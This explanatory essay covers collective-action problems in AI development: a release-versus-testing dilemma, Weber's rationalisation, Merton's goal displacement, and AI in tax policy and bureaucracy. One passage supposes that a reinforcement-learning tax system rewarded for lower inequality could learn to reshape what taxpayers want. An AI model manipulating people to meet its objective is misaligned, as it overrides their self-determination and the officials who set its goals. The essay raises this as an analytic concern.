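# How rational choices by AI developers and deployers can produce irrational collective results

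## How sensible choices can add up to a bad result

When many people or organisations act separately, each can make a good choice for itself and all of them can still end up with a result that none of them wanted. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have worked on this problem since the early 1950s. Sociologists had studied related problems earlier. Max Weber examined how calculation and impersonal rules spread through modern life, and Robert Merton examined how organisations defeat their own purposes. Researchers now apply ideas from both fields to artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies build the most capable systems and many other firms use them. The aggregate outcome is the overall result of all these actors' choices, whether or not anyone chose it.

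### Two developers and three months of testing

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each built a new AI model of about the same quality. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release now or test for another three months. The figures here are illustrative. The market is worth 12 units of profit. If both companies release on the same date, now or later, they get 6 each. If only one releases now, its head start earns it 9 and leaves 3 for the other. Each under-tested release also risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry through lost public trust and harsh new regulation. This risk has an expected cost of 2 to each company, regardless of whose model it is.

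| | B tests for three more months | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for three more months | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A releases now | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 7 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing. Releasing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and each gets 2. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. A company that went back to testing alone would drop from 2 to 1. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one company would gain by switching to release.

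Yet both companies would have had 6 if both had tested. Economists call their actual outcome Pareto-inferior because another possible outcome is better for at least one actor and worse for none. A social dilemma is a situation in which each actor's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome.

The gap between 2 and 6 comes from costs that neither company counts. When A releases early, it gains 3 in sales and loses 2 in accident risk, so it comes out 1 ahead. B loses 5. Three of those units are sales that move from B to A, but the added accident risk lowers the companies' combined total by 4 with every early release. The part of that risk that falls on B is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. People other than A and B bear costs too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point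 out in the *International AI Safety Report* that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Companies face a similar choice in practice. In April 2025 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing a Financial Times report, said that OpenAI gave its safety testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI responded that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a fictional version in which a senior engineer ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the table. Her worst outcome is to delay while the rival rushes, partly because she would be blamed for excessive caution and might lose her team. Such payoffs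 concern employees' careers as much as the company's finances.

Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to hold, and that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can face the same dilemma. Two laboratories could rank the four outcomes exactly as A and B do if each wanted the most careful company to lead and believed it was that company.

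Whether such a case is a social dilemma depends mainly on the value of the head start (3) and the accident cost that the releasing company itself bears (2). A company gains by releasing only if the head start is worth more than that cost. If the head start were worth only 1, a company that released alone would get 7 − 2 = 5, less than the 6 it would get by testing. Testing would then be the dominant strategy, and the problem would disappear. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) concede this limit to their argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They note that companies that enter a market late can learn from the front-runner's research and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and that these benefits may outweigh those of being first.

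A higher cost has the same effect as a smaller head start. If the law made a company pay for its rival's accident losses as well as its own, an early release would cost it 4, and testing would again be best whatever the rival did. Speed is also valuable to drug companies, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of harm. If the whole accident cost instead fell on the public, both companies would release early and each would get 6, the same as if both had tested. Only the public would be worse off, so there would be an externality but no social dilemma between developers.

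The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how easy it is to misread such tables. In every round, a player earns more from unsafe development than from safe development, whatever the other player does. But two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players only 1 each, so a single round is not a dilemma. The race as a whole becomes one only because risk builds up from round to round, and only if the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

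More trust between A and B would not by itself change A's choice here. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will test. A can then expect 6p + 1(1 − p) from testing and 7p + 2(1 − p) from releasing, so releasing is better by exactly 1 whatever p is. Askell and colleagues list high trust among the conditions that favour cooperation, but they define a collective action problem more loosely than a strict prisoner's dilemma. Under their definition, each company need only think it best to cut corners given what it expects the others to do. Where a company's best choice depends on its rival's, more trust can change its decision.

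The table also leaves out some features of real competition. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, can test a little more or a little less, and cannot always tell what a rival has done. Askell and colleagues expect a one-round game to be too pessimistic, because over repeated rounds a company can reward restraint and retaliate when a rival shows none. An early hint of this came in 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times and found that the players did not simply settle into the equilibrium. Formal race models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms adjust their speed at every moment.

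### The actors and what they optimise

Developers are only one part of the AI ecosystem, the set of actors whose choices about AI affect one another. In rough terms, each group tries to improve something different:

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seek revenue and market share, and they compete for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests by which buyers compare models.
- Investors seek a return on their capital, which usually means growth that they can see soon.
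- Chip suppliers seek sales of processors, and they sell more when developers train and run larger models.
- Evaluators, who test models inside or outside the companies, seek results that they can produce in time and compare across models.
- Deploying firms, which build AI into their own products and offices, seek lower labour cost and faster output.
- Users seek a good enough answer for little effort.
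- Regulators seek compliance that they can check, while the governments above them also want their own country's industry to stay ahead.

Pursuing one of these aims changes the payoff from pursuing the others. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a September 2026 commentary, linked the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI to the share listings both were preparing. It also linked President Trump's refusal of a slowdown to fear of losing ground to China. Investors who pay more for the market leader and governments that want their own companies in front both increase the value of the head start in the table.

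The list is a simplification. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if profit were their only motive because they want to examine a bad case, and they say they do not believe it. People who work at these companies often care what their products do. Askell and colleagues also warn that the assumption is risky because it can fulfil itself, since a company that expects only greed from its rivals has less reason to hold back.

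### Three senses of "irrational"

A collective result may deserve the word "irrational" for quite different reasons.

The collective result may be *worse by the actors' own lights*, meaning that everyone involved would prefer another outcome that was open to them. Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a working paper written with the help of AI tools, borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players go without helmets to gain a slight edge, but once everyone does it, no one has an edge and there are more injuries.

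People may put means before ends by pursuing a rule or measure for its own sake when they adopted it to serve another goal. Merton called this goal displacement. For example, a school that drills its pupils for an exam all spring can raise their marks while they understand less.

Or it may come from *efficient procedure that undermines values*, when a procedure works as intended but damages something important that its rules leave out. Weber described this as a conflict between formal and substantive rationality. A benefits office that refuses every late form treats all applicants alike and clears its queue, but it leaves a newly bereaved man who missed the deadline without money for rent.

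Each charge requires different proof. To show that a result is worse by the actors' own standards, one must know how they rank the outcomes, and no outside standard is needed. To show that means have displaced ends, one must know the original purpose and show that it has suffered. The charge against an efficient procedure depends on a value judgment, so a person who cares more about speed and equal treatment may accept every fact about the benefits office and still reject the complaint.

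When A and B both release, the result is worse by their own standards, because both prefer 6 to 2. They would be putting means before ends if they kept the three months of testing but ran only the tests they knew their models would pass. A loss to the companies is not always a loss to the public. In a price war, firms earn less but customers gain from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues note that competition law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing not to compete in this way.

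### Malice, faulty systems and accidents

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages intends harm, but neither A nor B intends any harm, and new managers who faced the same payoffs would make the same choice. When an AI system pursues a wrong goal, the fault is in that one system, and engineers can look for it. If A's engineers found and repaired such a fault, A would still face the payoffs in the table before its next release.

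The line between a social dilemma and an accident is less clear. An accident happens by chance, and the same events run again would usually turn out differently, whereas A and B would release early every time. But they choose only a level of risk, and chance then decides whether a given model fails. An investigator could therefore be right to call the failure an accident and also to trace the missing three months of testing to competition. Askell and colleagues quote Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's remark that sorting harms into accidents and misuse hides how a technology can create risk by shaping incentives. Blame is also hard to place because, as Bengio and colleagues point out in discussing liability, responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

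### Unintended and foreseen

Companies can foresee a bad result that none of them intended. Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences, but A and B can both work out from the table that they will end up with 2. If one company tests and the other does not, the one that tests gets 1. Dasdan describes such outcomes as visible and predictable to the people caught in them, and he makes the difficulty of enforcing an agreement one of his defining conditions. Foresight does help when companies can sign a binding deal and check that the others keep it. Askell and colleagues allow, however, that a company may cut its safety work without realising what will follow.

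Some developers do realise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes federal legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks voluntary measures by individual companies are insufficient and that only law can secure wide compliance. Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027.

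A company facing only the table's payoffs would not have done this. Amodei argues that visible restraint attracts recruits and so pressures rivals to match it. If he is right, restraint offsets part of the disadvantage it creates. He has an obvious interest in making this claim, and the delay was only partial, since UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued. Six weeks is also short, and it is not clear how long Anthropic would hold back if its rivals used the time to pull ahead.

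## Weber on rationalisation

Companies A and B reach a bad result because each responds sensibly to what the other may do. Max Weber (1864–1920), a German scholar and one of the founders of sociology, described a slower process. People adopt calculation and general rules to serve their own purposes. Over generations these methods spread until everyone has to live by them, including people who never shared those purposes. Weber used the term "rationalisation" for this spread of calculation, impersonal rules and control through social life.

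### Knowledge, impersonality and control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) divides rationalisation into growing knowledge, growing impersonality and growing control. The knowledge is mainly causal. People learn which means produce which results, and they stop explaining events by magic. Weber called this decline of magic *Entzauberung*, usually translated as "disenchantment". Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, prefers "de-magification", because Weber was not expressing a longing for a simpler past.

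Double-entry bookkeeping involves all three kinds of growth. A merchant who buys cloth for 100 florins on credit enters the sum twice, once as stock and once as debt. The two sides must balance, so she can find mistakes, and she can work out at any time whether the whole business is making or losing money. Her workers appear in the same books as a wage cost, next to the cloth and the rent. If she owns a distant branch, she can compare its figures with her own shop's and correct the manager.

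In a bureaucratic office, full-time officials with specialist training work in a hierarchy and decide each claim under general rules, whoever the applicant is. The lord of a manor, by contrast, could grant a favour to a tenant he liked. Weber thought industrial firms needed such offices because an owner who invests in a factory has to predict how courts and tax officials will treat it.

### Four types of rationality

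Weber never gave a short explanation of what he meant by "rational", and he often left out the adjective that would have shown which sense he intended. Kalberg surveyed Weber's major historical works and distinguished four types of rationality.

| Type | What people do | What guides them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Calculate the best means to everyday ends | Their own interests | A trader looks for the cheapest supplier |
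| Theoretical | Build abstract explanations | The wish to make sense of the world | A theologian works out why good people suffer |
| Substantive | Order their actions by values | A cluster of values, such as socialism or the loyalty of friends | A friend lends money without interest |
| Formal | Calculate under general rules | Laws, regulations and fixed procedures | An official gives a permit to anyone who meets the conditions |

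Weber contrasted formal and substantive rationality in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously. Formal rationality is the degree to which calculation and general rules govern action. Substantive rationality is the degree to which action or its results serve stated ultimate values. Weber did not specify which values, so egalitarianism, hedonism and Buddhism can each supply a standard. As he put it, "what is rational from one point of view may well be irrational from another".

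Readers often confuse formal and substantive rationality with two of Weber's four types of individual action. In *instrumentally rational* action, a person chooses means by their expected results. In *value-rational* action, she does something for its own sake, whatever its chances of success, like a pacifist who refuses to fight even if he will be killed for refusing. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates formal rationality with instrumental rationality, and substantive rationality with value-rationality.

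The social theorist Jon Elster warns against equating formal rationality with instrumental action, and substantive rationality with value-rational action, in *The Cambridge Companion to Weber*, edited by Turner (2000). He argues that formal and substantive rationality belong to institutions such as markets, courts and offices, while the types of action describe individuals. An official who applies a rule to a case need not be reasoning about means and ends. Substantive rationality also differs from value-rational action, because a ministry that aims to reduce poverty must watch the consequences of its policies, whereas a value-rational person disregards them.

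Kalberg sees a closer connection, since he traces formal rationality to people's capacity for means-end calculation and substantive rationality to their capacity for acting on values. But his own examples show that we cannot infer people's motives from the type of institution they belong to. Nineteenth-century Prussian civil servants started work punctually at eight because they believed in duty, so value-rational people ran a formally rational office. Some businessmen joined Calvinist sects to gain a reputation for honesty and win customers, so they used a religious institution instrumentally. Similarly, the staff of an AI company may care sincerely about safety while the company sets its release dates by revenue targets.

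### Capital accounting and need

Weber's main example of a conflict between formal and substantive rationality is capital accounting, in which a firm values everything it owns and owes in money and judges its success by profit or loss. Money makes this possible because it gives unlike things a common measure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug company can use a production line for either of two medicines, at a cost of 80,000 either way. One cures a fatal infection in 10,000 people who can pay 5 each, so it would bring in 50,000 and lose the company 30,000. The other clears up a mild rash for 2,000 people who can pay 100 each, so it would bring in 200,000 and earn a profit of 120,000. The company makes the rash cream. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has measured what economists call effective demand, meaning wants backed by money, and the people with the fatal infection have little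 money.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons explains Weber's reasoning in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the 1947 English translation of part of *Economy and Society*. Accurate calculation needs real prices, which come from competition between independent firms. In Weber's view, these prices reflect each side's chances in a struggle, so they need not lead to a supply of goods that anyone would consider fair or adequate. Capital accounting also needs markets free from outside interference, strict discipline inside the firm, and owners' secure control over materials, premises and labour. Weber therefore held that capital accounting reaches its highest formal rationality under conditions that are substantively irrational.

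Weber thought central planning would not remove the conflict, because planners would have to assign prices themselves, and these would be too arbitrary to support rational calculation. The balance is also unstable. When market results offend people's values, they press for interference, and enough interference can destroy the conditions that made the calculation accurate.

Here an efficient procedure undermines values. It is not a social dilemma, because the company's shareholders and the people with rashes would be worse off if the company switched to the cure. Weber also observed that formal equality before the law suits those with economic power better than those without property. Elster cautions that even if a system serves the powerful, they did not necessarily set it up for that purpose.

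### From religious duty to compulsion

Weber's best-known book, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), argues in four steps that one such order arose from the actions of people who were aiming at something quite different.

1. Calvinists believed that God had already decided who would be saved. They could not change the decision, but they looked for assurance, and they found it in disciplined work whose profits they saved and reinvested instead of enjoying.
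2. This discipline gave business a system that earlier merchants, who chased one lucky venture after another, had lacked. It helped to break the habit of working only as much as custom required.
3. Once enough firms worked methodically, the others had to follow. An owner who ignored the new standards lost his business, and a worker who would not adapt lost his job. (Competitive selection of this kind also occurs where religion plays no part.)
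4. The belief faded, but the order remained, because competition now enforced what conscience had once demanded. The Puritans had chosen to treat work as a calling, Weber wrote, whereas "we are forced to do so".

Weber supported the first two steps with comparisons. Florence had intense capitalist activity in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, but the ethic of methodical work flourished in eighteenth-century Pennsylvania, which was economically backward. He concluded that capitalism alone could not have produced the ethic. The comparison is suggestive, but the two places differ in too many ways for it to show how much religion contributed. Weber claimed only that religion was one influence among several.

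The last two steps do not depend on the religious history. They require only that the practice helps firms survive. New owners without any faith would face the same pressure, much as new managers at A and B would face the same payoffs. But Weber did not show that owners and workers would all prefer another order that was available to them, so his argument does not establish a social dilemma. It comes closer to goal displacement, since methodical work outlived its religious purpose, although modern owners have a new purpose for it in profit.

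### The iron cage

Near the end of the book, Weber calls the economic order that confines modern people a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. Parsons, who also translated this work, rendered the phrase as "iron cage", which became famous. The German is closer to "a shell as hard as steel", which the sociologist Peter Baehr used in the title of a 2001 article on the metaphor.

The word "shell" fits Weber's worry about character better than "cage". A prisoner in a cage stays the person he was and can walk out if someone opens the door, but a shell grows with the animal inside it, which could not simply leave. Weber feared that the modern order would produce "specialists without spirit", people who do a narrow task well and no longer ask what it is for. If he was right, removing the external pressure would not be enough to restore their freedom.

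Weber was unsure how rationalisation would end. He wrote that new prophets might arise, old ideas might revive, or society might become rigid and mechanical. He also expected people to disagree more about values, because science had discredited religion as a shared source of meaning without replacing it. Two people could then accept the same calculation and still have no common way to decide what goal it should serve.

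### What Weber did not claim

Weber offered no model of strategic choice and, as Elster points out, could not have anticipated game theory, which came decades later. He came closest when he remarked that a person who ignores a custom suffers annoyance as long as most others follow it. Elster treats such customs as equilibria. But Weber assigned no payoffs and did not ask whether everyone would be better off with another custom, so his work cannot show that a result is Pareto-inferior. His work does fit with later models in one respect, since he insisted that states and companies are only the combined result of what individuals do, and that no "collective personality" acts on its own.

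Weber also denied that history follows a universal law. He wrote that every culture has rationalised something, and that different parts of life change at different speeds. Ancient Rome had a highly rational legal system, which the Catholic countries of southern Europe adopted long before they industrialised. England, the first industrial country, did not adopt it. Kalberg notes that Weber knew about red tape, and that he called bureaucracy efficient mainly in comparison with feudal and patriarchal rule. Merton later objected that Weber had said too little about how rules can defeat their own purpose.

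Many readers nevertheless find Weber fatalistic. His open ending and his rejection of historical laws count against this reading, but other passages support it. In 1918 he asked how anyone could save "any remnants" of individual freedom, given a trend he called all-powerful, and he dismissed the hope that industrial societies could do without bureaucracy. He seems to have been fatalistic about bureaucracy's survival but much less so about what people might do within it.

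Critics also object that Weber underrated the freedom that predictable rules give. Someone who knows what tax she will owe and what a court will enforce can plan a business or a retirement without seeking anyone's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Weber with recognising this, so the dispute is mostly about how much weight he gave it.

Taxation offers some evidence for the critics. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) cites research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma on countries including Sweden and the United States. It found that people tend to obey laws and trust institutions more where the rules are clear and officials apply them consistently. Most Swedes can file a tax return with a tap on a phone. Americans face far more paperwork, and many suspect that others benefit more from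 the exemptions. This contrast counts against the idea that a more thorough bureaucracy always feels more oppressive, though it does not prove that clear rules produce trust, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

### An AI system that sets taxes

Mökander and Schroeder use Weber to separate two complaints about AI in government. Some systems fail, for example by discriminating against a minority, and better engineering can help with these failures. Other systems do what officials want, but people still object to the result. They examine this second kind by imagining a state whose citizens broadly agree that it should reduce economic inequality. Mökander and Schroeder admit that such agreement is unlikely.

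The state hands the design of its tax policy to an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Officials make three choices in advance:

- They define the goal, for instance a lower Gini coefficient, a measure that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it.
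- They decide what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions, credits and the kinds of income or wealth that the state taxes.
- They decide which data it may use. It would need detailed records of how individuals and groups earn, own and behave.

The system then experiments on the whole population. It might raise a tax credit for some households but not others, compare the groups' responses, extend the better version and start again. Because it tests policies on the same people it will tax, it avoids a common weakness of policy trials, which is that their results may not hold elsewhere. The experiments never end because people and the economy keep changing.

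Mökander and Schroeder say that no country has the data for this, not even highly digitised Sweden. The closest technical work they describe is *The AI Economist* by Stephan Zheng and colleagues (2022), a simulation in which both the taxpayers and the government learn over time. Its tax policies produced higher social welfare than standard alternatives. This makes the idea technically plausible, but the simulation cannot show how real taxpayers would react.

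Mökander and Schroeder find three tensions in their imagined system. One is that it would pursue equality at the expense of other political values, such as freedom, because such software gives no weight to anything outside its goal and constraints. Officials could add freedom as a constraint, but they would then have to decide how much equality to give up for it, which the software could not do for them.

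The system would also override citizens' sense of what they owe one another. Many people regard tax as a contribution to a shared society, but the system would treat them as sources of revenue and subjects of an experiment. Ordinary tax authorities already treat people this way to some extent. Mökander and Schroeder also acknowledge that taxation is only one part of life.

Finally, the system would weaken people's self-determination. People are supposed to choose the ends, and science to supply the means. But a system that scores well when inequality falls may learn to change what taxpayers want, and would then be shaping the ends it was built to serve. This is the most serious of the three problems, because a more capable system would make it worse. It is also the most speculative, because Mökander and Schroeder support it with the history of how tax systems have influenced public attitudes,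 not with a test of an AI system doing the same.

They add that uneven enforcement has so far protected people from the full effect of their laws. A clerk at the benefits office might quietly accept the bereaved man's late form. Software that applied every rule exactly would remove that protection, and people might discover that they dislike the laws they have. But a clerk who bends a rule for one applicant can refuse to bend it for the next. For that reason, Sparks and Jayaram defend automated rule in *Rule by Automation* (2022) as a safeguard against officials' arbitrary power, an argument that Mökander and Schroeder partly accept.

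They claim the system would be beneficial because officials would have to state its goal openly and precisely. Few voters can follow the details of tax law, but most can argue about whether the state should aim for equal incomes, equal opportunities or something else.

Most of this extends Weber directly. He regarded taxation as one of the activities through which bureaucracies grew, and the imagined tax system would increase the state's knowledge, treat people impersonally and tighten control over them. But Mökander and Schroeder define rationalisation as the spread of instrumental rationality, and so lose the distinction that Elster draws. By Elster's definition, a tax system that aims at a particular distribution of income is substantively rational. Its procedure relies heavily on calculation and it serves one stated value very well, but its critics object on behalf of other values.

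The thought experiment also differs from Weber's account on predictability. Weber valued fixed rules partly because citizens could plan around them. A tax policy that never stops changing would make it harder for citizens to predict what the state will do, even though the state could predict their behaviour more easily.

### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give reasons to doubt the benefit Mökander and Schroeder hope for. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that optimisation cannot settle a conflict between aims that have no common measure. Public agencies constantly face such conflicts. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Officials at every level keep revising their goals and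 methods as they learn what is possible. A precise goal for an AI system would make one choice visible, as Mökander and Schroeder say, but it could also commit officials to that choice too early.

Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples. Each lets large numbers of people coordinate by replacing a complicated reality with a simple summary, such as a price or a census category. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, do something similar with enormous collections of text. Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.

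The grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago is one example. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load, and honest traders on all sides gained from knowing what they were buying. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain with poor until the blend just reached a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical.

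LLMs could help one branch of an organisation understand another's jargon, which Farrell and Shalizi say would be useful to the American armed forces. They expect worse results with unusual cases. An official can use an odd case to rethink what a rule means, while a statistical model applies the patterns it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Better models may reduce these errors, although Farrell and Shalizi think any statistical model will trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Their argument about conflicting aims does not depend on how capable the model is. They make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using LLMs will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

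Compared with the tax example, this account is only loosely related to Weber. Its main source is Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited attention use organisations to reach decisions that are good enough. He was not trying to explain how calculation spread through history. Farrell and Shalizi mention a "Weberian" approach mostly when describing and rejecting a proposal by Justin Bullock and colleagues (2025) to give official decisions to dispassionate AI agents.

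Another reason to treat the comparison between LLMs and bureaucracies as an analogy is that a model's decisions may be harder to analyse than an official's. In Kalberg's account, an office is formally rational because its officials follow general rules that people can analyse. Farrell and Shalizi report that some of the categories inside an LLM may match no human concept. An office that relied on such a model could be thoroughly impersonal and still be less formally rational than the one it replaced. If a clerk misapplies a written rule, the applicant's lawyer can point to the rule. If a model refuses the application, the lawyer might be sure that something was wrong but unable to say what, as the Chicago farmers were.

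## Merton on unanticipated consequences and bureaucratic dysfunction

A clerk can also do harm by applying a written rule correctly. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton explained how careful, well-run offices come to do this. He was building on his 1936 work on the broader question of why people who act with a clear purpose so often get results they did not expect.

### Five reasons for unexpected results

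Merton's 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, begins with a footnote listing earlier writers on the subject, among them Machiavelli, Adam Smith, Marx and Weber. *A Mertonian Toolkit*, by the historian Jerry Muller, quotes Merton's complaint that nobody had noticed these writers were discussing the same problem because their terms varied so much. Merton identified five causes of unanticipated consequences.

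The first is ignorance. Nobody can know everything relevant to a decision, and finding out more takes time and money, so it is often sensible to act on incomplete information. A town may widen a congested road without knowing how many drivers had been avoiding it because of the traffic.

People also make errors in using the information they have. Merton emphasised errors of habit, in which people repeat what worked before without checking that circumstances are still the same. A general who won his last war behind fortifications may build more of them and lose to an enemy who drives around them.

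Merton called his third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the intended result so badly that she does not consider the other consequences of her action. A hospital manager ordered to cut waiting times this quarter might cancel staff training without asking how this will affect patients next year. Muller points out that this differs from ordinary ignorance because the manager has narrowed her own attention.

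Basic values can have a similar effect. A person who does something because it is right may consider the consequences irrelevant, but the action still has consequences. Merton's example was the Protestants Weber had studied. Their self-denial led them to build up wealth, which later weakened that self-denial.

The last cause is public prediction, which can change what people do and so change the outcome. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer under capitalism. Merton suggested that this prediction encouraged workers to organise, and that their unions then slowed the trend.

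Better information would reduce ignorance and some kinds of error, but it would do little for a manager who avoids looking at the consequences or a believer who does not care about them. It would not change the result for companies A and B, because they already foresee it.

### The bank run

Merton returned to predictions in 1948 with the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a false belief about a situation in a way that makes the belief true. His best-known example is a run on a sound bank.

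Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank owes its depositors 100 million. It has 10 million in cash and loans worth 95 million, so it can cover its debts. A false rumour that it is failing leads depositors to withdraw 40 million. The bank pays out its cash and must raise another 30 million by selling loans in a hurry. If buyers offer only 60 per cent of what the loans are worth, the bank has to sell 50 million worth of them. It then has loans worth 45 million and still owes 60 million, so it can no longer cover its debts and the rumour has become true.

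A depositor who knows that the rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw her money if she expects others to believe it. Her best choice depends on what she thinks the others will do, whereas releasing early was best for A whatever B did. Reassurance can therefore stop a bank run, and Muller notes that people leave their money in the bank if a regulator convincingly promises that deposits are safe. If an AI company's best choice depended on its rival's in the same way, a false belief that the rival was rushing could start a rush.

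Merton also described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents what it predicts. Muller gives the example of the biblical prophet Jonah, who warned the people of Nineveh that God would destroy them. They repented and God spared the city. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because if the disaster never happens, the warning may have worked or may have been wrong from the start.

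### How reliable offices become rigid

Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* applies this interest in unexpected results to the kind of office Weber described. The argument has four steps in the version reprinted in Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957).

1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to its rules.
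2. This devotion turns the rules into absolutes. Officials stop thinking of them as means to a purpose.
3. The officials then have trouble adapting to special conditions that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. As a result, the same features that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

Merton explains the second step by comparing an office to a bridge, which engineers build to carry more than the expected load. An office instils more loyalty to its rules than it strictly needs, so that officials will follow them even when tired or under pressure. Officials then become loyal to the details of the rules and lose sight of the aims behind them.

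Career incentives have the same effect. Officials who conform can expect a pension, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority. An official who bends a rule for an applicant risks some of this and usually gains nothing, so she becomes timid. Because promotion is by seniority, colleagues seldom compete, and they tend to defend one another against outsiders. Merton repeats an account by the political scientist A. Lawrence Lowell of how British officials could deal with an elected superior who tried to dominate them. They brought him more documents than he could sign, let alone read.

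Merton thought that pride in the work probably mattered more than such interests. People who have mastered a routine resist changes that others impose on it, and he observed that even pickpockets enjoy a difficult theft for the prestige it brings. The motive affects what might help. An official who refuses exceptions to protect her pension is choosing sensibly, and she could choose differently if promised that she would not suffer for using her judgment. That promise would be less likely to sway an official who believes in the rule.

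Merton used two terms for what happens to such officials. *Trained incapacity*, which he took from the economist Thorstein Veblen, means that a person's skills become blind spots when conditions change. In an example Merton borrowed from the critic Kenneth Burke, a farmer trains his chickens to come for food when he rings a bell, and they still come when he rings it to gather them for slaughter. *Goal displacement* happens when a rule or other means becomes an end in itself. The chickens still want food but use a method that no longer works, whereas an official who has displaced her goal may apply the method perfectly and no longer ask what it is for. An AI developer could likewise pursue a higher benchmark score without asking what the score is for.

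### The case of Bernt Balchen

Merton's main example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen. The law required five years of continuous residence in the United States, but he then left the country with Byrd's expedition. He travelled on a ship that carried the American flag and stayed at a base called Little America, in a region that the United States had a claim to. In 1931 the naturalisation authorities refused him citizenship papers because he had been abroad.

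A residence rule presumably exists to ensure that new citizens have a real connection with the country. Balchen seemed to have one, since he had spent his absence serving on an American expedition, but the officials followed the rule exactly and turned him away.

The case is weaker evidence for the second step. Merton quotes a newspaper report that he found in a book by the lawyer Thurman Arnold. The report gives the officials' reason for their decision but does not show how they felt about the rule. To count Little America as American soil, the bureau would have had to take a position on an international question that it had no authority to decide. Even officials who thought the result absurd could have made the same decision for that reason.

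Another of Merton's examples has a similar weakness. Unemployed men at the Greenwich Employment Exchange in London complained that the clerks were abrupt and acted superior, which seemed to show the effects of impersonal rules. But Merton adds in a footnote that E. W. Bakke, who recorded the complaints, saw little harshness. The clerks were rushed and had no time for pleasantries. Merton did not claim to have settled such questions. He ended the essay by calling for empirical studies of several, including whether bureaucracies select especially submissive or domineering people and whether holding office makes people more domineering.

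### What Merton adds to Weber

Merton accepted most of Weber's description of bureaucracy, including its precision, speed and expert control, but objected that Weber had dealt almost entirely with what bureaucracy achieves. Merton added that its failures come from the same source. An office that trains its staff to follow the rules with every applicant will handle ordinary applicants quickly and fairly, and for the same reason it will fail an applicant like Balchen.

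The two writers also describe different kinds of failure. The drug company that makes rash cream achieves its aim of making a profit, whereas the office Merton describes fails to achieve its aim because its officials put means before ends.

A rule can still be worth keeping if it occasionally fails. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 980 of 1,000 cases, while officials using their own judgment would get 950 right. The office should keep the rule, even though it gets the other 20 cases wrong. Merton saw the advantages of impersonality. Rules protect junior staff from arbitrary superiors, and when an official treats someone personally, other people call it favouritism or graft.

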